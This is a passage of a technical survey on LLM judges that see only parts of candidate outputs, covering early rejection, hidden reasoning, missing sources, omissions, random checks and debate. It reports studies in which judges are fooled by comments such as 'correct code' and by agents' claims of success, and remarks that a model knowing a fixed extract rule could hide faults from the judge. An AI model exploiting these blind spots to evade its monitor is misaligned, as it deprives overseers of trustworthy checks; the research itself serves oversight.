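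L = f(m) · [(1 − a)^m − (1 − b)^m]

Here f(m) is the chance that no two correct candidates meet, which is 1 for one correct candidate, 0.93 for two, 0.80 for three and 0.62 for four. With b = 0.75, the added risk is:

| Correct candidates (m) | a = 0.70 | a = 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 points | 10.0 points |
| 2 | 2.6 points | 5.6 points |
| 3 | 0.9 points | 2.2 points |
| 4 | 0.3 points | 0.7 points |

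In return, the round saves 8(1 − ρ) full comparisons, or about seven when ρ = 0.12 and four when ρ = 0.5. The partial check is worthwhile if L, averaged over the expected problems, is smaller than the accuracy those comparisons would add elsewhere. This average somewhat overstates the loss, since later rounds would have rejected some of the correct candidates anyway.

If one problem in ten has only one correct candidate, one in ten has two, and the rest have none or many, then L averages about 0.8 points at a = 0.70. Spending the saved tokens on a larger pool could plausibly gain more than that. If half the problems have only one correct candidate and a = 0.65, L averages at least 5 points, and full views are probably better.

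Developers can estimate m by multiplying the model's success rate by sixteen, and can get a and b from the preliminary test described earlier. In mathematics, the row for m = 1 applies after merging, however many candidates reached the correct answer. For code, the same row is safer when the correct programs all use a method the judge tends to distrust.

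## Judging a solution from its opening while it is still being written

CAPS and the other methods so far reduce how much the judge reads, but the model still writes every candidate in full before the judge rejects any. If a judge could recognize a failing solution from its first few hundred tokens, the model could stop there instead of writing the rest. How much writing this saves depends on how early the judge can recognize failure.

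### Stopping candidates partway

Early rejection works like this:

1. The model starts N candidates and writes the same number of tokens for each.
2. A judge, or a smaller model trained for scoring, scores the unfinished candidates.
3. The software stops the ones with the lowest scores, often half of them.
4. The model continues the rest, either to the end or to another check.
5. A final judge chooses among the finished candidates.

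Suppose a model is writing sixteen candidate solutions that would each reach 4,000 tokens, or 64,000 in total. If the software stops half of them after 1,000 tokens, the model writes 16 × 1,000 + 8 × 3,000 = 40,000 tokens, 37.5% fewer. The judge reads 16,000 tokens of openings, plus its instructions.

A developer could spend the saving on about 25 candidates instead of 16. But this helps only if correct candidates usually survive the check. Let t be the fraction of a candidate that exists at the check, and k the share of candidates that continue. An average candidate then takes t + (1 − t)k as much writing as a full one. For the same amount of writing, the final judge gets more correct candidates than before if each correct one survives with a probability above

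t + (1 − t)k

When half the candidates continue, the formula gives:

| Point of the check | Writing saved | Survival rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of the way through | 45% | 55% |
| 25% | 37.5% | 62.5% |
| 50% | 25% | 75% |
| 75% | 12.5% | 87.5% |

Stopping candidates at random would keep a correct candidate half the time, so a very early check needs to be only slightly better than chance. A late check has to be much more accurate because less writing is left to save. These figures don't include the judge's reading, which makes every check a little less worthwhile.

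### An unfinished solution has no outcome yet

An opening, which researchers call a prefix, has no final answer, so the judge can't reject a solution for having an impossible one, such as a probability above 1. The model may also go on to correct a mistake in the opening, or make its first mistake later.

Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Before the Rollout Ends*, define the value of an unfinished attempt as the probability that the same model will succeed if it continues from there. Even a perfect judge can therefore be unsure of the outcome, and it can't resolve that uncertainty by reading further, as it could with a finished solution, because the rest hasn't been written yet.

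This also makes a judge's accuracy on openings hard to measure. If the model finishes an attempt once and fails, the chance of success from that opening could still have been 0.3 or 0.7. Yao and colleagues therefore report how often the attempt the judge chose goes on to succeed, rather than the judge's accuracy on individual openings.

### Where the first mistake falls

*Cliff*, a training method that Han, Wang and colleagues (2026) published in September, provides some evidence on when solutions go wrong. A stronger teacher model finds the first mistake in each wrong solution, and training then penalizes the text from that point on more heavily than the text before it.

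The teacher reads the whole solution alongside a reference solution and is instructed never to flag a failed attempt that the solution later corrects. A judge that sees only the opening can't follow such an instruction, because it can't see which attempts will be corrected. If it rejects every solution with a visible mistake, it will also reject some that would have recovered, like those in Jia and Mu's experiments.

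When Han and colleagues trained Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, on mathematics, the first mistake in its wrong solutions moved later for about 50 training steps, then settled about halfway through the text on average. The researchers don't report how widely the first mistakes were spread around that average. If they were spread evenly through the text, a judge reading only the first quarter would find a mistake in a quarter of the wrong solutions.

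An even spread of first errors would also limit the saving. A single check after a fraction t of each solution could stop a share t of the wrong candidates and save the remaining 1 − t of each, or t(1 − t) of all the text in wrong candidates. This is at most 25%, with the check halfway through. Checking after every sentence could save up to half, but would require many more calls to the judge.

In a coding solution, a mistake may be visible in the reasoning, before the code begins. According to the teacher's instructions, a faulty line often carries out a decision already stated in the reasoning above it, and the teacher should then report the reasoning. The teacher is also told to ignore slow algorithms, so the double loop in the pair-counting example wouldn't count as a mistake.

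Finding the first mistake is difficult even with the whole solution available. Han and colleagues tested teacher models on 50 correct and 50 incorrect mathematics solutions. Qwen3-32B judged 91 of the 100 correctly when given a correct reference, but only 60 when given an incorrect one. Even with the correct reference, it placed the first mistake within one sentence of the human label only 57% of the time. A judge deciding whether to stop a candidate normally has no reference.

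### Early scores and later scores

Early rejection was first used on ordinary chat requests. In *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection*, Sun, Haider and colleagues (2024) start generating more responses than a graphics processor has memory to finish. When memory is nearly full, a reward model (a model trained to score responses) scores the unfinished ones. The software stops a fixed share with the lowest scores, such as the bottom half, and repeats this whenever memory fills up again.

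In one example, a model generated 1,000 responses to a prompt, and each was scored after 256 tokens. Stopping every response that at that point scored below the eventual winner would have saved about 85.5% of the tokens without changing the final choice. But this saving relies on hindsight, because nobody knows at 256 tokens which response will win.

On one processor, the practical method still reached reward scores that would have taken 16 to 32 processors if the model had finished every response. Sun and colleagues also had GPT-4-Turbo compare the chosen responses with the best of 120 finished ones. Averaged over three models, GPT-4-Turbo preferred the responses chosen with early rejection 66.2% of the time, and those chosen from 3,840 finished responses 62.9% of the time.

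Early judging suits chat because the opening of a response often determines much of its reward model score. Sun and colleagues give the example of a user who asks how to steal money from a bank account. One response opens with a refusal and another starts to explain how hackers work, and their scores already differ widely at that point. If a mathematics solution goes wrong on its thirtieth line, its opening gives no such sign.

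Cheshmi, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating LLM Reasoning via Early Rejection with Partial Reward Modeling*, applied the idea to mathematics using process reward models, which score the individual steps of a solution. With sixteen candidates, the language model writes the first 32, 64 or 128 tokens of each candidate's next step, and the software keeps the four candidates with the highest scores. The language model then finishes those steps and continues each candidate in four different ways.

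The correlation between a step's early score and its final score was about 0.78 after 32 tokens and above 0.9 after 64, where it leveled off. This comes close to measuring how much a judge must see, but the same reward model gives both scores. The correlation can be high even if the model scores wrong steps highly both early and at the end, so it doesn't show how well an early score predicts a correct answer.

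The openings are also long compared with the steps. Cheshmi and colleagues model a step's final score as the sum of small independent contributions from its L tokens. The score after τ tokens includes the first τ of these, so the correlation between the two is

√(τ / L)

They report that their measurements follow this curve. By the same formula, the correlation would be only 0.58 after the reward model has seen a third of the step, 0.78 after about 61%, and 0.9 after 81%. Even at 0.9, the reward model would put about one pair in seven in the wrong order if the scores are roughly normally distributed.

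They also prove an upper limit on the probability of rejecting the best candidate:

(N − 1) · e^(−Δ² / 4σ²)

Δ is the smallest expected lead of the best candidate over any other, and σ measures the noise in the scores. With sixteen candidates, the lead has to be about five times the noise to bring this limit below 3%. The length of the opening doesn't appear in the formula, so reading more helps only if it increases the lead relative to the noise.

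The accuracy of the final answers is more informative. These are the results on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, with sixteen candidates:

| Tokens scored | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|
| First 32 | 44.6% | 51.4% |
| First 64 | 48.7% | 55.6% |
| First 128 | 48.7% | 60.4% |
| Whole step | 49.1% | 54.1% |

In Cheshmi and colleagues' work on early rejection, scoring after 32 tokens lowered accuracy by 4.5 points with Llama and 2.7 with Qwen. Scoring after 64 tokens lowered it by only 0.4 points with Llama. They nevertheless describe early rejection as saving computation without lowering accuracy.

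Strangely, Qwen scored 6 points higher when the reward model judged 128 tokens than when it judged the whole step. The 128-token run also used about half as much computing power as the whole-step run, and less than the runs with 32 or 64 tokens. Perhaps 128 tokens often cover more than one step, so the reward model compared longer pieces of text less often. If so, the last two rows don't compare a shorter view with a longer one.

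### Coding agents judged after 20 steps

Early rejection can save more computation with coding agents, because one attempt can take millions of tokens. Yao and colleagues tested it on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 reported issues from real software projects. For each issue, an agent reads files, edits code and runs commands, and the tests are run only on the finished patch.

In their method, Contextual Early Reward (CER), the agent starts eight attempts and pauses each after 20 steps. A model compares the attempts and writes a list of weighted criteria for this particular issue, such as whether the agent has found the relevant code. To write the list, it draws on lessons from earlier tasks. The judge then scores each attempt on every criterion, citing evidence from the steps so far, and the total is the weighted average

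s = Σ wₖrₖ / Σ wₖ

where rₖ is the score on criterion k and wₖ its weight. The agent can then finish the best attempt, or extend the leading ones by another 20 steps for a new round of judging. The software drops any continuation that scores worse than the attempt it extends.

The table shows how often the chosen attempt fixed the issue, along with the tokens used per issue by the agent and the judge.

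| Basis for the choice | Nemotron 3 Ultra | Tokens | Qwen 3.6 27B | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 58.6% | 3.2M | 64.5% | 0.6M |
| CER, 20 steps | 64.8% | 4.0M | 68.6% | 1.9M |
| CER, 40 steps | 65.2% | 6.3M | 70.2% | 4.0M |
| CER, 60 steps | 67.6% | 9.1M | 71.4% | 5.0M |
| CER, 80 steps | 67.6% | 11.2M | 71.0% | 5.3M |
| Best other judge, whole attempts | 63.4% | 26.0M | 69.4% | 5.4M |
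| Perfect choice among eight | 76.2% | 25.2M | 78.6% | 5.1M |

The first 20 steps were enough for a useful choice. With Nemotron, judging at that point closed 35% of the gap between a random choice and a perfect one, and judging up to 60 steps closed 51%. With Qwen, the figures were 29% and 49%. Yao and colleagues suggest why failure shows so early. They read the attempts and found that agents often recover from small detours, such as opening the wrong file, but rarely abandon a wrong first idea about what causes the bug.

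The rise from 20 to 60 steps reflects more search as well as more evidence, because each extra round also lets the agent branch out again from the best attempts. The differences are also modest, since the 2.8-point gain with Nemotron is 14 issues out of 500. Yao and colleagues couldn't estimate how much the results would vary with new attempts, because generating them would have cost too much.

Many attempts had already finished by the later checks. After 60 steps, all of Qwen's attempts were still unfinished on only 17 issues. Yao and colleagues therefore also report results for issues where every attempt was unfinished at the check. On these issues, CER beat the best judge of whole attempts by about 2 points with Nemotron at every length. With Qwen, CER was 1.1 points behind at 20 steps and 2.1 points ahead at 40.

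The judge that saw only the first 20 steps did better than the judge that saw whole attempts, but it also had lessons from earlier tasks, and over half of the lessons that CER retrieved came from the same software project as the issue. The comparison shows that a judge with such lessons can choose early, but not that the later steps contain nothing useful.

The quality of the judge mattered more than the number of steps it saw. Yao and colleagues also tested OpenHands Critic, a model trained to predict test results, on the first 20, 40, 60 and 80 steps of the same kind of attempts. With Nemotron, the attempts it chose succeeded 57.8%, 58.4%, 60.4% and 59.6% of the time, compared with 58.6% for attempts chosen at random. With Qwen, its choices never beat random selection by more than 0.1 percentage points.

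In a separate experiment, Yao and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen 3.5 9B, using a judge's scores for the first 40 steps of each attempt as the reward. The trained model fixed 51.6% of new issues, compared with 49.7% after training on complete attempts and their test results. Yet when two attempts at an issue had different test results, the early scores ranked them correctly only 60.9% of the time. The judge had criteria that a stronger model had written after seeing successful and failed attempts at the same issue, so a judge without such criteria would probably do worse.

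### When early guidance does worse than none

Early choices can also make the final result worse. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested judge-guided beam search on open-ended questions in science and medicine. At each step, the model writes N continuations, the judge scores each partial response from 0 to 100 for its potential to become a good answer, and the search keeps the best B. The judge even had the criteria that a separate model, GPT-OSS-120B, later used to grade the finished answers.

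With Llama-3.1-8B as the writer, the average grades out of 100 were:

| | Science | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| One response, no judge | 55.1 | 52.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B as judge, N = 4, B = 1 | 40.5 | 46.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B as judge, N = 20, B = 5 | 51.0 | 60.4 |
| Qwen3-30B as judge, N = 4, B = 1 | 45.7 | 53.0 |
| Qwen3-30B as judge, N = 20, B = 5 | 54.8 | 66.0 |

On science questions, the guided answers were worse than a single unguided response in every setting. When the same judges chose among complete responses, they improved the result in all 32 settings, with an average gain of 7.8 points from only four responses. So the judges often failed to recognize a good opening even though they could recognize a good complete answer. Choosing partial responses at random should give about the same grade as using no judge, so a loss of nearly 15 points suggests that the judge preferred worse openings,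 unless writing the answer in pieces was harmful. A weaker writer, Qwen2.5-1.5B, improved in every setting.

The worst results came from keeping a single partial response. Everything that follows in the beam search then depends on that choice, while keeping five leaves alternatives. Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Verify to Amplify* that wrongly accepting a step is often more harmful than wrongly rejecting one. The model can try again after a wrong rejection, but after a wrong acceptance it builds on the error. When the candidates are already finished, however, rejecting the only correct one is final.

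A judge that sees only openings may also favor a confident plan or a familiar method over a correct but unusual start, though the evidence for this is indirect. Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, point out that a model may restate the problem or list its constraints without finding a strategy. Such steps contain no error and can score well without bringing the solution closer to an answer. The checker that Balcan and colleagues analyze likewise approves any valid step, whether or not it makes progress.

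In one version of the training in *Cliff*, Han and colleagues gave the correct text before the first mistake as much credit as a correct solution. The resulting model wrote longer answers than the one trained without that credit (an average of 1,959 tokens, compared with 1,506) and was less accurate (64.0%, compared with 65.7%). Han and colleagues attribute this to the model extending the safe part of its reasoning before attempting the hard part.

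Fadeeva and colleagues combine two scores to judge an unfinished solution. One estimates whether the latest step is correct, and the other estimates whether the solution will reach the right answer from there. To train the second, they had a model continue each opening ten times and recorded how often it reached the right answer. They accept steps at random, with a higher probability for higher scores, so an unusual step with a low score can still be accepted. Their method improved average accuracy over both voting and beam search.

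Ten continuations give only a rough estimate of an opening's value, with a standard error of about 16 percentage points when the true value is 50%. Generating them is practical for short mathematics problems, but a coding agent like Nemotron uses about 3 million tokens per attempt, so labeling a single opening this way could take tens of millions of tokens.

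## Which parts of an output help a judge, and what is missed when details are hidden

Once a solution is finished, a developer can hide parts of it from the judge, such as the comments, the reasoning or the second half of the program. Several experiments have given judges the same outputs with different material hidden. The results suggest that hiding the explanation around a program has little effect on how well judges reject weak solutions, while hiding the requirements the output had to meet makes them much worse at it.

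### Programs with and without the surrounding text

*CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gave twelve judges pairs of programs for the same contest problem, where exactly one program in each pair passed all the tests. The judges saw the pairs in three forms: the model's whole response, the code with its comments, and the code alone. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, to limit the effect of position. The table gives the judges' average accuracy, with a separate column for each model that wrote the programs.

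| What the judges saw | Average | Gemini-2.5-Pro | Gemini-2.5-Flash | Claude-3.7-Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole response | 71.4% | 65.4% | 69.4% | 79.5% |
| Code with comments | 70.3% | 62.1% | 69.3% | 79.5% |
| Code without comments | 69.3% | 60.8% | 67.8% | 79.2% |

Reducing the response to bare code lowered performance by about 2 points on average. Almost all the benefit of the text around the code came from Gemini-2.5-Pro's responses. That text made no real difference for Gemini-2.5-Flash, and Claude usually returned only code, so its first two rows are the same.

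The two strongest judges in this test did about as well with only the code as with the whole response, although Jiang and colleagues recommend showing the whole response. Gemini-2.5-Pro was right 82.0% of the time with commented code and 80.6% with the whole response. Claude-4-Sonnet was right 79.3% of the time with bare code and 79.0% with the whole response. Swapping the order of the two programs had a much larger effect, changing some judges' accuracy by up to 14 points.

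Bare code is therefore an attractive partial view. It keeps every line that runs and could be much shorter than the full view in CAPS, which includes the candidate's reasoning. However, the responses in this test seem to have contained ordinary explanations, so the result may not carry over to the long reasoning that some models write before they answer.

Comments can also mislead a judge. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) added comments that didn't change what the programs did to 200 correct and 200 incorrect programs in each of five languages. When the words "correct code" appeared at the top, Claude-3.5-Sonnet recognized 79.3% of the correct Java programs, up from 61.7%, but only 65.5% of the incorrect ones, down from 84.8%. Comments that described the wrong task lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on correct Java programs from 86.5% to 59.8%. These judges date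 from 2024, and newer ones may be harder to fool. The comment's position still matters when a judge sees only part of a program, because an extract of the opening lines keeps the claim of correctness and drops much of the code that would contradict it.

### An agent's patch and its reasoning

A coding agent leaves a patch, which is the set of lines it changed, and a much longer record of its thoughts, actions and results. Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *R2E-Gym*, tested how much that record helps. Their agent made 26 attempts at each issue in SWE-bench Verified, and at least one attempt worked on 64.4% of the issues. They then trained a separate judge for each kind of input:

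| Basis for the choice | Issues fixed |
|---|---|
| Single attempt | 34.4% |
| Judge that reads only the patch | 37.6% |
| Judge that reads the patch and the record | 42.8% |

Hiding the record from the judge reduced the gain from selection by 5.2 points, or about three fifths. Each judge was trained separately, so some of the difference may come from what the judges learned rather than what they could see.

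The record probably helps because a patch shows little of the surrounding code. The record contains the files the agent read and the output of the commands it ran, and the agent's mistake may also appear there in plain words. *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (2026) traces defects in patches back to false claims in the agent's reasoning. The agent usually made these claims before submitting the patch, and often before finishing it.

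But the record also contains the agent's claims about its own work. Jain and colleagues examined a wrong patch to SymPy, a mathematics library, that their judge had approved. The judge's attention weights, which control how strongly each part of the text influences the model's calculation, were highest on passages claiming that the fix worked and that the agent had covered the edge cases. Attention weights are only a rough guide to why a model gave an answer, but the judges in Moon and colleagues' experiment also gave credit for mere assertions of success. When Jain and colleagues combined the judge with tests, which are unaffected by such assertions, the chosen patches fixed 51.0% of the issues, compared with 43.7% for tests alone.

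This is a concern for the version of the CAPS extract with the last 50 words of the reasoning, where a model is most likely to declare success. An extract with the commands the model ran and their results would give the judge something to check. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) separates these two kinds of evidence when judging an agent's next action. One of its judges reads only the proposed action, while another also reads the output it would produce.

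A developer can also hide material deliberately to keep a judge from taking too much for granted. *Independent Patch Verification for Coding Agents with a Bidirectional Reconstruct-and-Verify Framework* (2026) describes a method that gives a model two partial views. In one, the model sees the issue and the agent's record but not the patch, and works out why a repair should work. In the other, it sees the patch and its context but not the issue, and infers which problem the patch solves. It then compares both accounts with the original issue. If the patch solves a slightly different problem, the second account should reveal it, because the model couldn't assume that the patch matched the issue. This method takes extra reading, so it hides material to make the check more independent, not to shorten it.

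*SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) raised the maximum length its judge could read from 32,000 tokens to 256,000, and the share of issues fixed by the chosen attempts rose from 67.4% to 74.4%. The gain comes from scoring more attempts, because only 12.5% of them fit within the lower limit and the judge couldn't score the rest. The result therefore doesn't show what a judge loses when it reads a shortened attempt.

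### The material that an output has to respect

A judge also needs something to check the output against. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) left each output whole and varied what the judge saw with it, such as the source documents or the user's instructions. In one example, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and the assistant answered that its three source passages didn't allow it to determine the cost. A judge that saw only this answer found nothing wrong with it in three runs. When the same judge also saw the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a price of $100–$300 per square foot.

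Kumar and colleagues then tested three judges on 300 answers from RAGTruth, a dataset in which people had marked the errors. They scored each judge by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of real errors the judge finds with the share of its complaints that are right. The most capable judge, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 0.217 without the source, while a mid-tier judge with the source scored 0.336.

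A second dataset had 1,100 claims, each with a document that either supported it or didn't. The three judges' accuracy, averaged over supported and unsupported claims, was 57–59% without the document and 78–80% with it. Opus cost 10 to 17 times as much per token as the cheapest judge, so within this price range a better judge couldn't make up for a missing document.

Without the source, the judges mostly erred by flagging correct text. They flagged 73–80% of the text in answers that had no errors, compared with 25–57% when they had the source. False alarms are the worse kind of mistake for a judge that eliminates candidates. CAPS avoids this problem because its judge always receives the complete problem statement.

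Giving a judge more correct material doesn't always help. On news summaries, the judge's accuracy, averaged over correct and incorrect sentences, was 56.5% without the article and 76.9% with it. It dropped to 61.8% when Kumar and colleagues added a good human-written summary. Two good summaries can include different facts, and the judge apparently treated facts missing from the human summary as errors. On questions with one right answer, though, giving the judge that answer raised its accuracy from 64.5% to 91.9%.

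### A tenth of the source

Kumar and colleagues also tested how much of the source the judge needed. For each claim in an answer, they kept only the three closest sentences in the source. With these sentences, which made up 11% of the source, the judge found 90.8% of the marked errors, compared with 92.7% when it saw the whole source. However, false complaints rose from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer, so the shortened source missed the target the researchers had set in advance. When the judge saw only the other 89% of the source, it made nearly three times as many false complaints.

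Kumar and colleagues shortened the source and left the answer whole, so their result is not directly comparable with that of CAPS, whose extracts contain about 6% of an average candidate. Their judge read every claim, and their method needed all the claims to select the matching source sentences. The experiment therefore does not show how many faults a judge would find in a tenth of a candidate.

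Software can also find the relevant text more easily for a claim about a passage than for a bug in a program. It can match a claim about the price of a second floor to the sentences about prices, but it can't use a program's first five lines to locate a wrong inequality on line 60. The result still supports choosing text by relevance instead of position when there is some way to tell what is relevant.

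### Feedback from a judge that can't see the requirements

A judge's mistakes can do more damage when a model acts on them. To measure this, Kumar and colleagues used IFEval, a set of instructions with constraints that software can check, such as a word limit or a required format. Two small models wrote 1,080 responses, which met 84% of the 1,664 constraints. A judge then listed the faults in each response, the model that wrote the response revised it, and software checked the constraints again.

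| What the model received | Constraints met after revision |
|---|---|
| Report from a judge that saw only the response | 70% |
| Only an instruction to revise | 87% |
| Report from a judge that also saw the instruction | 88% |
| Exact list of the failed constraints | 90% |

The uninformed judge's reports were worse than no report. With them, the models fixed 90 constraints, about as many as the 98 they fixed when simply told to revise. But they also broke 331 constraints that the original responses had met, compared with 56 without a report. The judge had complained about 185 of those 331 constraints, and the rest were broken as side effects of other edits. On a sample of 300 responses, the damage grew over three rounds, with the share of constraints met falling from 85.1% to 68.3%.

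This judge hadn't seen the task at all, and few real judges know so little. In a later run, the judge saw the user's request but not the constraints on format, length and keywords, as if these were in a system prompt it couldn't see. Acting on its feedback still lowered the share of constraints met by 8.0 points. When the judge saw a random 63% of the constraints, its feedback raised the share by 4.2 points, nearly as much as the 4.8 points when it saw all of them. Perhaps even an incomplete list shows a judge what kind of constraint to look for.

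The harm depends on the task. On a set of factual questions, a judge without the source material lowered correct answers from 77% to 73%, but a bare instruction to revise lowered them to 74%, so most of the loss may have come from revising. On grade-school arithmetic, the bare instruction was the most harmful, cutting correct solutions from 88% to 69%. Kumar and colleagues derived their predictions from a general theory of regulators, such as thermostats. Only 32 of the 81 predictions they tested met the thresholds they had set, so their measurements are more convincing than the theory.

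### Faults and omissions outside the extract

An extract hides any implementation-level fault in the lines that it leaves out. Such faults can be small and easy to miss even in plain sight. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, describe an issue that asked Django, a web framework, to reject values other than True and False in one kind of database query. The agent edited the right code, added a test and wrote this condition to detect invalid values:

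```
self.rhs not in (True, False)
```

In Python, the number 1 equals True, so this condition doesn't detect it. Django still accepts 1, and the patch failed the official test. Even a judge that skimmed the whole patch would probably have approved it, because the plan was right and the code appears to implement it.

Omissions are harder to judge from an extract than visible mistakes, because the judge has to look everywhere the missing content could be to confirm that it's absent. If an extract doesn't mention a required check, the check may be elsewhere in the output.

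Judges have difficulty detecting omissions even when they see the full text. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) made pairs of medical consultation notes that differed in one fact, then gave judges the complete notes and the consultation transcript. When the flawed note contained an added or altered fact, the judges scored it below the good one 79–94% of the time, depending on how the researchers set up the judge. When the flawed note left out a fact, they did so only 50–63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

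It is almost impossible for a judge that sees only an extract of a note to tell whether the note omits a fact. Fox and colleagues found that 32% of the facts in the good notes appeared in more than one place. Suppose a complete note records 25 facts, eight of them twice, and a judge sees a random quarter of the text. On average, 17.25 of the 25 facts won't appear in the extract. If the note omits a fact that would have appeared once, the average rises only to 17.5. The judge will reject practically every complete note if it counts each missing fact as an omission, and will catch no omissions if it assumes the missing facts are elsewhere in the note.

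Omissions are also common in code. In Guo and colleagues' main set of 154 submissions by GPT-5.4, 101 were defective, and 76 of these lacked some required behavior. When reviewers saw only the issue and the patch, Llama-3.1-8B accepted all nine omissions in one part of the set, and GPT-4.1 caught only 27%. Even a complete patch shows only the lines that the agent changed, so a branch that the agent never wrote does not appear in it.

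One remedy is to tell the judge what to look for. Guo and colleagues deleted one branch from each of 15 correct patches. Llama-3.1-8B caught 7% of these defects without help and 100% when told what was missing. In practice nobody knows what is missing, and giving reviewers an automatically generated list of possible gaps made them reject too many acceptable submissions. With such a list, GPT-4.1 caught 91% of the defective submissions in one set but also rejected 86% of the acceptable ones.

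Fox and colleagues had a model list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. The more sensitive of their two versions caught 36.9% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the complete notes. Both versions failed when another part of the note restated the missing fact.

A checklist like this could work with short views if software searched the whole output for each item and gave the judge only the matching passages. Neither study tested this, and the software would have to recognize that a requirement had been met, whatever form the candidate used.

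Running the code can also reveal missing behavior, but only if the test checks for it. Guo and colleagues had a model write a test for each patch and kept the test only if the original code failed it. Of the patches that failed their tests, 82% were defective, but only 30% of those that passed were acceptable. Both figures are close to chance, since 74% of all submissions in that set were defective and 26% were acceptable. These tests were much less useful than the ready-made tests Orlanski and colleagues ran on contest programs.

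### Whether more text is always better

Hiding part of an output may hide the decisive fault, but a judge that sees everything can also overlook a fault because there is so much text around it. Guo and colleagues tested six reviewers, and none of them reached its best balance between catching defects and accepting good patches when given the complete record of the agent's work. Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B caught just 17% of the omissions when it read the full record.

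*Time to REFLECT* (2026) reports a more direct test with research agents, which search the web and write reports. The researchers inserted one flaw into one step of an agent's work and asked judges to score the original and the altered version. A judge succeeded if it gave the altered version a lower score. The table shows how often judges succeeded with flaws in the agent's reasoning, when they scored everything at once and when they scored individual steps:

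| Judge | Whole record | Individual steps |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 3.6% | 25.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0% | 34.3% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 25.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.9% | 56.4% |

Every judge did far better with individual steps than with the whole record, but part of the improvement may come from counting equal scores as failures. A judge that gives a whole record 8 out of 10 may well give it the same score after one step changes. Such ties would explain how Qwen3-32B could get 0.0%, since picking at random would succeed about half the time. Some failures, such as shallow reflection or drifting off topic, were easier to see in the whole record.

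These results favor dividing a long output into pieces, but this doesn't reduce how much the judge has to read. If the judge doesn't know where the flaw is, it still has to read every step to find it.

Longer source material can also lower accuracy by reducing the share of it that a judge sees. *PLAYLISTEVAL* (Islam and Song, 2026) tested judges of answers about collections of videos and found that accuracy fell steadily as the collections grew from 1 hour to 100 hours. The judges received only 128 frames, which at 100 hours is one frame every 47 minutes if evenly spaced. They probably did worse because they saw less of the material, not because they had too much to read. Choosing frames by their relevance to the question recovered up to 10.5 points, although the best search method found the right segments only 37.9% of the time.

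Kumar and colleagues found that missing evidence hurt a judge's performance much more than irrelevant text did. On questions from RAGTruth, mixing the right source with up to ten irrelevant documents reduced the share of errors the judge found by 2 to 5 percentage points. Removing the source reduced it by about 32 points, from 92.3% to 60.7%.

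## Who chooses what the judge sees: fixed rules, random checks and debate

CAPS chooses its extracts by a fixed rule. A developer could instead pick lines at random, have a model summarize the solution, let the judge request more of the solution, or have an opposing model point out a fault. These methods differ mainly in who has to find the fault. Finding one bad line in a long program can mean reading nearly all of it, but checking a line that has already been flagged may take only a few seconds.

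### Fixed rules and random samples

Suppose a 200-line program has one bad line. A judge that reads 20 random lines will see it 10% of the time, and would have to read 180 to see it 90% of the time.

Reading the first 20 lines also finds it 10% of the time. A fixed rule does better only when faults tend to be in the part it selects. It also skips the same lines every time, so a second reading adds nothing, and a model that learned the rule could keep faults out of the part the judge sees. A model can't predict which lines a random sample will include, and a second sample consists mostly of new lines.

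But scattered lines are hard to interpret. The program in the pair-counting example is slow because one loop is inside another, so the judge has to see the opening lines of both loops. Twenty separate random lines out of 200 include both about 1% of the time, compared with about 10% for a random block of 20 neighboring lines.

Random reading works much better when there are many faults:

| Bad lines among 200 | Chance that 20 random lines include one |
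|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 19% |
| 10 | 66% |
| 20 | 89% |

### Proofs that a few random checks can test

In a probabilistically checkable proof, the writer uses a redundant format in which any proof of a false statement is wrong in many places. A reader can then detect a false statement by checking a few places at random.

A simple code shows how rewriting can spread an error. It turns three original bits into eight encoded bits, one for each way to choose some, all or none of the originals. An encoded bit is 0 if the chosen bits add up to an even number and 1 if they add up to an odd number. Each original bit is included in four of the eight choices, so changing it changes four encoded bits. A full proof system also needs random checks that the encoded bits follow this rule and that the solution they encode is valid.

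The PCP theorem, a result from the 1990s, shows that this is possible for any problem whose solutions a computer can check efficiently. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) explain in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that a reader needs only three random bits of the rewritten solution for a meaningful check. One check can miss a wrong solution, but repeating the check makes this unlikely. If each check catches a wrong solution 10% of the time, 50 checks miss it only 0.5% of the time, however long the solution is.

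Ordinary programs and derivations don't have this redundancy. The wrong inequality in the pair-counting example is a single missing character, and a derivation's only mistake can likewise be a single division by zero. Rewriting programs and derivations in the special form would require a precise mathematical definition of correctness, which many tasks lack. The PCP theorem also doesn't hold when correctness depends on a black box, such as human judgment.

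Some conclusions are naturally redundant, however, so a false one requires many errors. Suppose a model reports that two thirds of 600 studies support a drug, when in fact fewer than half do. It must have misreported at least 100 studies, so checking 20 at random would expose at least one false report about 97% of the time. Checking 20 random lines out of 200 would find a single bad line only 10% of the time.

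*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) proves a general version of this for computations that rely on many answers from an outside source, such as human experts or the web. If the result stays the same when up to a share ε of the answers are wrong, and the model's questions don't depend on earlier answers, a checker needs to verify only about 1/ε answers. The model also has to prove that it asked the right questions. But if the result depends on every answer being right, as it usually does with code, the checker may have to verify them all.

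### An opponent that points at the fault

In debate, the two opposing models choose what to show the judge. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the method in *AI safety via debate*, basing it on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

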